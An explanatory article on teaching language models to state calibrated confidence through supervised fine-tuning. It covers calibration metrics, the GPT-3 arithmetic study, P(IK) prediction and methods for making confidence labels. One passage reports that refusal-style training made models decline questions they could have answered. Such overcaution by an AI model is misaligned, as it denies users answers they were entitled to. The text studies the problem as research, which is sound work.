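# Teaching language models to state their confidence through supervised fine-tuning

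## What stated confidence is and how its accuracy is measured

A user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it replies "1869. Confidence: 80%." The answer is right, but one correct answer tells the user almost nothing about whether 80% was a good number, because 80% is a claim about many answers. The number is good if about four in five answers marked 80% are correct, and if answers with higher numbers are correct more often than answers with lower ones.

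A model's stated confidence is the probability of being right that it writes in its reply, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". Research papers mostly call it verbalized confidence. If the number is trustworthy, an organisation can accept the safe answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. Anyone can read it, even when the maker of a commercial model gives users access only to its text. Models rarely produce trustworthy numbers unprompted, so researchers have tried to train them to. The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions that come with an answer and the confidence statement it should give.

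### Tokens, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always adds the most probable token, so the same question normally gets the same answer. Under sampling it draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so ten runs on the canal question might give "1869" seven times and other years three times. The model generates the digits after "Confidence:" the same way it generates the rest of the text, and they need not match the probabilities behind the answer. A model that gives "1869" in seven runs out of ten can still write 95% after it every time.

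Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on pairs, each an input x and the output y that the model should produce for it. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities, to lower the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token of the desired output. To teach stated confidence, researchers make a confidence label, say "Confidence: 70%", part of that output.

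Many of them save memory with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Ten answers, three scores

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the absolute values. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 60% to the other five, two of which are right. The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, but its stated confidence still provides some discrimination because the answers it marked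 90% are right more often.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert.$$

For these ten answers, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If three of the 90% answers and four of the 60% answers had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.25, while a single wide bin would let the errors cancel and give 0.05. Papers also use different formulas. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard questions written by experts, reports a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. For the original ten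 answers, this gives 0.158. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81; the two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and the score 0.225. Squaring matters because it makes the score proper, meaning that the true probability is the best number to report. If an answer is right with probability p and the model writes c, the expected score is

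$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and this is lowest exactly at c = p. The plain difference |c − z| lacks that property: it would reward a model for writing 100% whenever its chance of being right exceeded one half.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

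$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 expected from chance.

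A second model gives the same ten answers and writes 60% after every one. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for all of them.

| Stated confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
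| 80% on the first five, 40% on the other five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The first model has the better Brier score despite its worse calibration because calibration error is only part of the score. An identity in the appendix of *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, expresses the Brier score as the squared RMS calibration error plus "refinement", which is the average of acc × (1 − acc) over the confidence levels. Refinement is small when the answers at each level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The first model's score is 0.025 + 0.200, and the constant model's is 0 + 0.240. In the last row of the table, the first model's confidences are corrected without changing their order, which removes the calibration term and leaves refinement and AUROC unchanged.

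A constant number can also match a model's accuracy overall but not on each topic. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If the first five questions were on history and the other five on chemistry, the model that always writes 60% would be 20 points too low on history and 20 points too high on chemistry, even though its overall calibration would be perfect. Nor does a model have to be accurate to be calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is wrong every time and writes 0% every time has no calibration error.

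A real model can also be badly calibrated and still discriminate fairly well between problems it will solve and problems it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each before it tried. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, almost the same as in the worked example. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Its estimates were very poor as probabilities but still a fair guide to where to spend effort. The AUROC is a loose estimate,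 though, because there were only nine successes, some of them on linked problems.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

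### Why untrained models need teaching

Most models that companies have tuned to follow instructions state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which introduces the fine-tuning method CalibSFT, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per question from three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers had the same few high values as the right ones. On harder material in the audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on the same items.

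Instruction tuning is one cause of inaccurate stated confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models, before and after tuning, for a percentage on each answer option of a multiple-choice test. ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 before tuning and from 0.41 to 0.71 after it, in the chat format that ordinary users see. Three of every four options were wrong, which makes this a harsher test than asking only about the model's chosen answer. But the models were also poorly calibrated before tuning, so instruction tuning does not simply destroy an existing ability to give sensible percentages.

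*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a good prompt might be enough to get well-calibrated confidence from a model. It found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote out was typically better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, estimated from ten samples, and often had about half the ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in all six of the newer models they tested. The written percentage had a higher ECE than the probability the model assigned to the token "true" when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct.

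The accuracy of stated confidence varies among the largest commercial models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on six reasoning, coding and image benchmarks and found ECEs between 0.025 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 0.117 and 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models. The best Brier score was 0.103, but five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Newer releases also differ in the confidence they state. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

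A model's calibration error can also fall simply because the model answers more questions correctly. When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, every model had an RMS calibration error above 80%. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026, the ten most accurate models, leaving out one with no figure, ranged from 20% to 57%. Some of that drop comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that writes 100% after every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration error falls whenever its accuracy rises. One leaderboard entry with 46.4% accuracy has a calibration error of 51%, only slightly better than the 53.6% it would get by writing 100% every time. Another, with 46.5% accuracy, has a calibration error of 20%, so it must be assigning confidence differently.

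Training a model to state its confidence is useful only if the model has usable information about its own reliability, and there is evidence that it does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted a probe, a small linear model that reads a network's internal activations, to Qwen2.5-7B while it answered questions under a prompt that never mentioned confidence. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly over repeated attempts. The direction in the activations associated with high stated confidence was nearly unrelated to the probe's output. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when writing its confidence, a problem that fine-tuning might fix.

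### Calibrated to the world, or faithful to the model

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all compare confidence with whether the model's answers are correct. Confidence can also be judged by whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the spread of the model's own answers, which may differ from its accuracy. Suppose a model is sampled ten times on the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. If it then writes "Sydney, 90%", its confidence is faithful even though the answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues call the errors that remain under perfect faithfulness "honest mistakes", which can be corrected only by improving the model's knowledge.

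The definition comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). For a reply that makes one claim, faithfulness is

$$F = 1 - \lvert D - C \rvert,$$

where D is how decisive the claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and C is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, estimate C as the share of sampled replies that do not contradict the claim. They sample because greedy decoding yields one answer and hides the spread. "Sydney, 90%" scores a perfect 1. The model that writes 60% after everything scores only 0.6 on a question where all ten samples agree, however good its ECE. To score a whole set of questions, Eikema and colleagues average F within bands of C and then across the bands, so that a model that always sounds certain lands near 0.5. Three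 instruction-tuned open models, before any further training, scored 0.52 or 0.53.

Faithfulness is easier to train for because it needs no answer key, but it produces calibrated confidence only if agreement among samples tracks accuracy. Matta and colleagues stress that treating the spread of samples as a model's belief is already an assumption, since the randomness comes from the decoding procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that how well agreement tracks accuracy varies by model and task. On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, agreement among ten samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.391 for the stated number, so a more faithful number would have been far better calibrated. On the multiple-choice test SuperGPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse, with an ECE of 0.059 for its stated confidence and 0.241 for agreement among its samples.

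## The first demonstration, with GPT-3 on arithmetic

Supervised training for stated confidence began with simple arithmetic. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to problems such as 952 − 55, then tested it on kinds of question not in the training set. To their knowledge, no model had previously expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. There were partial precedents in 2020. Lin and colleagues credit the writer Gwern Branwen with getting GPT-3 to state its confidence on simple trivia using only a prompt, and a group at Facebook AI Research trained a chatbot to sound less sure when it was likely to be wrong.

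### A chatbot with a second model to judge it

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Facebook (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot built for casual conversation, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They gave it questions from TriviaQA, a large public trivia dataset, and paid annotators to judge whether each answer was right and how sure it sounded. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of the answers right. In the final comparison, it sounded confident on 1,062 of the 3,793 questions, and 13.7% of those confident answers were right.

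Their remedy combined a calibrator with a fine-tuned version of BlenderBot. The calibrator was a small network that took BlenderBot's internal activations for a question and answer and output the probability that the answer was right. They trained it on 50,000 TriviaQA questions. The fine-tuned BlenderBot rewrote an answer to sound ignorant, doubtful or certain, depending on a control token in its input, while trying to keep the content the same. The system used the token for certainty if the calibrator's probability was above 0.375 and the token for doubt otherwise.

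The new system gave only 72 confident-sounding answers, of which 38.9% were right, nearly three times the earlier share. That made 28 answers that were both confident and right, down from about 145 with the original chatbot. This is probably the right tradeoff for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, but the improvement came mostly from hedging almost every answer.

The calibrator had an ECE of 0.018, but one that returned 5% for every answer would also have had an ECE near zero. Versions that used only the question did almost as well as the full calibrator, so the type of question provided much of the useful information.

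In this design, a second network assesses BlenderBot's answers and controls how confident they sound. Mielke and colleagues suggested that later work could build the right level of confidence into the chatbot itself, and training GPT-3 on arithmetic did something close to that.

### Twenty-one kinds of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 model, "davinci", which has 175 billion parameters. Arithmetic suited them because a program can generate any number of questions and check the answers, and because some kinds of question are predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. Copying human expressions of doubt is also less useful in arithmetic, because GPT-3 and people find different things hard. GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they are at problems like 2 × 3 × 7. Smaller models were too weak for the test because they got so many questions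 wrong that stating 0% confidence every time would have been reasonably well calibrated.

The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks in three groups. Most tasks have sub-tasks that differ in how many digits the numbers have and how they are written ("1000" or "1,000").

| Group | Role in the main experiment | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
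| Multi-answer | Test | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. |
| Multiply-divide | Test | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? |

The test groups differ from the training group in difficulty as well as subject. Multi-answer questions have many right answers, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 65%, compared with 21% on add-subtract. Its accuracy on multiply-divide was even lower.

### How they made the labels

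To make the training set, Lin and colleagues generated 100 random questions for each add-subtract sub-task and recorded GPT-3's answers under greedy decoding, which gave them roughly 10,000 examples. The confidence label was GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task T, rounded down to a whole percentage:

$$\hat{p}_T = \mathbb{E}_{q \in T}\big[\mathbb{I}(a_q)\big], \qquad \text{label} = \lfloor 100\,\hat{p}_T \rfloor\%,$$

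where the indicator I is 1 if the answer to question q is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is group accuracy, so every example from the same sub-task has the same label whether or not its answer is right. In one training example, GPT-3 had answered 17 to "What is 6 + 5 + 7?" and the label was 36%. A correct answer to another sum of three numbers would also have had the label 36%.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that such labels can be poor for individual questions, since an easy sum may belong to a hard group. Later projects have often computed a label for each question instead, as *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) did for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

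Each training input contained the question and the answer GPT-3 had already given, and the desired output was only the confidence. The evaluation also held GPT-3's original answers fixed, so any difference in the scores comes from the confidence statements. The experiment therefore can't show whether this training makes a model's answers better or worse.

A second version of the training replaced percentages with five words. Each word stood for a range of 20 percentage points and was scored as the midpoint of that range (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Lin and colleagues first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which worked very slightly better, and used these names in the reported experiments. GPT-3 evidently learned what the names stood for from the training examples, without relying on the ordinary meaning of words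 like "high". The results with words therefore concern an arbitrary five-symbol code and provide little evidence about hedges that a user would recognise.

### Results on the two test sets

The paper scores confidence in two ways. Mean squared error (MSE) is the Brier score under another name. Mean absolute deviation (MAD) measures calibration alone. It sorts the answers by confidence into K bins that each hold the same number of answers, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

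$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b_i) - \mathrm{conf}(b_i)\rvert.$$

This is ECE with bins of equal size, so no weights are necessary. The paper multiplies both scores by 100, and lower is better.

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with three alternatives. The first was the length-normalised probability that GPT-3, without fine-tuning, assigned to the tokens of its answer. The second was the probability of "True" from a separate GPT-3 fine-tuned to label a question and answer "True" or "False". The third was a constant confidence, chosen to minimise MSE on the training set.

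| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write a percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Trained to write one of five names | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

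The written percentages were clearly the best on multi-answer questions, but on multiply-divide they were no better than the constant baseline on MSE (15.5 against 15.3) and much worse on MAD (19.0 against 8.5). Lin and colleagues point out that the constant has an advantage on multiply-divide because GPT-3's accuracy there is close to its accuracy on the training questions. They conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both test sets, but for the percentages their figures support this only on multi-answer questions.

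The constant's scores can show how much of the difference comes from this. If a test set has accuracy a, a constant c has an MSE of (c − a)² + a(1 − a) and a MAD of |c − a|. Solving these equations for both test sets gives a constant of about 26% and GPT-3 accuracies of about 58% on multi-answer questions and 18% on multiply-divide questions. (These accuracies are averages over questions, so they differ a little from the medians.) Someone who knew the accuracies in advance and always stated them as their confidence would have an MSE of 24.4 on multi-answer and 14.6 on multiply-divide. The trained percentages had a lower MSE than that on multi-answer but not on multiply-divide, so on multi-answer questions they must have been higher on average for GPT-3's right answers than for its wrong ones.

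The MSE for the five names followed the reverse pattern: it was worse than 24.4 on multi-answer but better than 14.6 on multiply-divide. Neither format was better overall, and each had only one training run, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference.

### Too little confidence on easier questions

The trained model was underconfident on the multi-answer questions. In one example from Lin and colleagues, it gave only 45% confidence to the answer 518 for "Name any number smaller than 621", which is plainly correct. It had learned from sums that GPT-3 mostly got wrong, so most of its labels were low, and it didn't raise its confidence enough on easier questions. The other methods had larger errors. The probability of "True" had a MAD of 38.4 on these questions, worse than the constant's.

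The limited set of labels may have contributed. Lin and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model would write a given percentage, such as 96%, only if exactly that number had appeared in training. If so, a training set with few high labels would leave the model few high percentages to choose from.

They also swapped the groups, training on multiply-divide and testing on the other two. On add-subtract, the written percentages had an MSE of 17.0, compared with 20.1 for a constant, though untrained GPT-3's answer probabilities did better, at 15.5. On multi-answer questions, the percentages did much worse than in the main experiment, with MSE rising from 22.0 to 36.3 and MAD from 16.4 to 40.7. Labels above 50% were now very rare in training, but most of the multi-answer tasks required them. The five names did better, with an MSE of 30.5 and a MAD of 30.2. Both experiments suggest that the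 model's confidence on new questions depends heavily on how difficult its training questions were.

### Why they stopped training early

Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 of their roughly 10,000 examples because fitting the labels more closely can make the MSE worse. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right, so both examples are labelled 50%. If the model writes 100% after the right answer and 0% after the wrong one, its MSE is zero, but it misses both labels. To lower the training loss, it must write 50% after both answers, which raises its MSE to 0.25.

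During training, the loss against the labels kept falling while the MSE against the true outcomes levelled off or rose, even on the training questions. They used this, not the test sets, to decide when to stop training. The labels average away whether each individual answer was right, but that information still influenced the final model because it determined how long they trained it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on the outputs it tries, could avoid the mismatch by scoring the stated confidence directly against the outcome. Lin and colleagues described their approach as less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. They chose it because it was easier to implement through OpenAI's API and was an interesting test of generalisation. In TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022), Hilton added that reinforcement learning would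 need reliable information about whether the model's claims are correct, which gets harder to obtain as models become more capable. Fine-tuning on labels based on accuracy needs the same information.

### Fifty examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They put k add-subtract examples, each with an answer and a confidence label, in the prompt before a test question, with k ranging from 1 to 50. With few examples, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. Its calibration began to improve at around 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the model fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples.

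The prompt contained a new random set of examples for every question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last example. GPT-3's stated confidence was the average of its five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability, instead of the single token chosen by greedy decoding. This averaging helps most when there are few examples, and it was not applied to the fine-tuned model, so the comparison makes the prompt look slightly better than it would in ordinary use.

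Fifty examples can't cover 109 kinds of addition and subtraction, let alone multiplication or prime numbers. Lin and colleagues took the result as a sign that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chance of being right, and that the examples showed it what to report. They also tested this explanation in other ways, and it fits with what Miao and Ungar found using a probe on Qwen2.5-7B four years later.

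Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the original experiment. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down davinci on 4 January 2024, along with the original fine-tuning service and the models customers had trained with it.

### Predicting success before answering

Two months after the GPT-3 paper, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which describes a related experiment on a wider range of tasks. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The models make this prediction before proposing any answer, so it is about the question, whereas GPT-3's stated confidence was about a particular answer.

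They collected 30 sampled answers to each question and used the success rate as the target. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The loss was cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the label. For this question the total is

$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the success rate itself. The target therefore belongs to one question, unlike GPT-3's labels, which covered a whole sub-task.

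Kadavath and colleagues got this probability from a value head, an extra output layer that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a single number. They trained it together with the rest of the model. They had also tried having the model write its confidence, by answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help this version on unfamiliar tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they set it aside, though they thought it worth returning to.

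The transfer test used two 52-billion-parameter models, one trained only on TriviaQA and the other on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing word in a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
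|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its Brier score on them was 0.194, which training on arithmetic reduced to 0.042. The problem was mainly its overall level of confidence, much as GPT-3 had been too cautious on multi-answer questions. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. The models were generally underconfident on tasks outside their training, although larger models transferred better.

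GSM8K is the only task in the table that was new to both models. Training on four tasks instead of one raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 and improved calibration, but the errors went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier score also fell from 0.200 to 0.121, but this is less informative because the model failed most of these problems, so low predictions alone would give a good score.

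The predictions also responded to information in the prompt, even though training had used questions without supporting material. A 52-billion-parameter model gave an 18% probability that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised that probability to 78%. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints with faulty reasoning produced lower values than good hints, although they still partly misled the models. Hints from unrelated problems lowered the prediction.

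## Where the confidence labels come from

Training a model to write "Confidence: 70%" requires examples labeled with the right confidence, but no dataset records the true probability that a model's answer is right. A confidence of 70% means that about 70% of answers given that confidence should be right, so researchers estimate the label from a set of cases. They have used similar questions, repeated attempts at the same question, and other answers that the model gave just as consistently. The same answer can get very different labels depending on which set they use.

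### Five labels for one answer

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra", the right answer, twice. Suppose also that it gets 60% of questions about capitals right, and that on a separate set of graded questions, 65% of the answers it gave in eight out of ten samples were right, compared with 15% of those it gave in two out of ten.

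| Label | Calculation | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | Cost per training question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy | Share of similar questions answered correctly | 60% | 60% | One graded answer |
| Single grade | 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0% | 100% | One graded answer |
| Success rate | Share of samples that are correct | 20% | 20% | Ten graded samples |
| Agreement | Share of samples that match the answer | 80% | 20% | Ten samples |
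| Mapped agreement | Accuracy of held-out answers with the same agreement | 65% | 15% | Ten samples, plus a graded held-out set |

Agreement is the faithful label because it measures how often the model's answers match. If 80% of its answers are "Sydney", then "Sydney, 80%" gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, while "Sydney, 20%" scores 0.4 and "Sydney, 0%" scores 0.2.

The success rate is the calibrated label for this question. A model that wrote 20% after all ten answers would be right two times out of ten, but a reader could not use that number to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The agreement labels put 80% on the eight wrong answers and 20% on the two right ones. Their Brier score is 0.64, which is worse than 0.16 for the success rate and 0.25 for writing 50% every time.

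Confidence labels taken from single grades have a Brier score of zero here only because each label contains the outcome it is scored against. The trained model won't have an answer key, so it can reproduce these labels only if it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Mapped agreement also scores poorly on this question, at 0.48. It is calibrated over the whole held-out set, where 65% of the answers with this much agreement are right. "Sydney" is among the 35% that are wrong.

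The success rate applies to a model that samples its answers. Under greedy decoding, the same model would probably answer "Sydney" every time, so its chance of being right on this question would be zero.

### Labels made with an answer key

Lin and colleagues used group accuracy as the confidence label for GPT-3. This method requires just one graded answer per question, but it works only where questions fall into natural groups.

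In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B answer each training question once and compared the answer with the reference. If the two matched, the training text ended with "I am sure", and otherwise with "I am unsure". The text always contained the reference answer, even when the model had given a different one, so the label records whether the model knew the answer before fine-tuning. For example, a model that answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would train on "Canberra" followed by "I am unsure".

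Zhang and colleagues scored the models they trained with sure/unsure labels by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy above each threshold. They tested on subject areas left out of training in ParaRel, a set of factual questions. LLaMA-13B scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored lower (74.6, compared with 78.1). These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, and the confidence score combined the probability of the word "sure" with the probability of the answer. The researchers list using only two levels of confidence as a limitation.

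Two-valued labels can also conflict with each other. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), Zhu, Ma and colleagues examined a variant in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong. Many of these questions had internal representations almost identical to those of questions the model got right, so training pushed the model to refuse some inputs and answer very similar ones. They cite results showing that such training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%, because the model refused questions it could have answered.

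To fix this, they used agreement to choose the examples, keeping the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. That would tend to leave out a question like the one about Australia, which the model answers fairly consistently but wrongly.

Success rates avoid the sharp division by grading several samples. For a question x with K sampled answers, the label is

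$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k),$$

where R is 1 if answer a_k is right and 0 if it is wrong. This formula comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, who used it to correct a fault in on-policy distillation. In that method, a copy of the model that can see extra information, such as the solution, guides the training of the model itself. The copy has good reason to write a confidence near 100%, but the model learns to write it too, and it will face new questions without the solution.

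After one such procedure, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on science questions averaged 93.5%, 12.9 points above its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence in the training text with the model's own success rate, the average fell to 77.0%, 3.3 points below its accuracy. The same change helped Olmo-3-7B much less, reducing its overconfidence from 31.9 points to 22.7. Zhang and colleagues used a different training loss from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but either method can use success rates as labels.

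A success rate is the same for every answer to a question, so Wang and colleagues average it with the grade of the individual answer. Success rates also take intermediate values less often than the formula suggests. Wang and colleagues took 50 samples per question, and 61% of their labels were still exactly 0% or 100%, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time.

### Agreement, and mistakes that repeat

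Agreement needs no answer key. If n_a of the N sampled answers match answer a, the label is

$$f(a) = \frac{n_a}{N}.$$

Deciding whether two answers match can be difficult. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra." are the same answer, but a program that compares strings would count them separately. For short answers, stripping punctuation and standardising capitals is enough. For longer ones, researchers often use a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. SaySelf, a method that also trains the model to explain its uncertainty, takes its labels from clusters of similar answers.

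Uncertainty-aware instruction tuning (UaIT), a 2024 method in this family, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to express the uncertainty measured in their own generated answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a version that uses sentences instead of numbers. The base model answered each of 200 questions ten times, and the variation in meaning among its answers served as a stand-in for the truth. Commercial models such as GPT-5 then wrote sentences that conveyed the corresponding level of doubt, and the training set had 40 of these for each question.

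*R-Tuning* includes a direct comparison of agreement with grading. In a variant called R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and computed the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where p_j is the share of samples that gave answer j. The value is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. For the split between Sydney and Canberra it is 0.50. They marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the rest "sure". This variant had a higher average precision than the graded version in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Labels made without an answer key were thus competitive for ranking answers, though a rule that always calls half the questions unsure can't produce calibrated probabilities.

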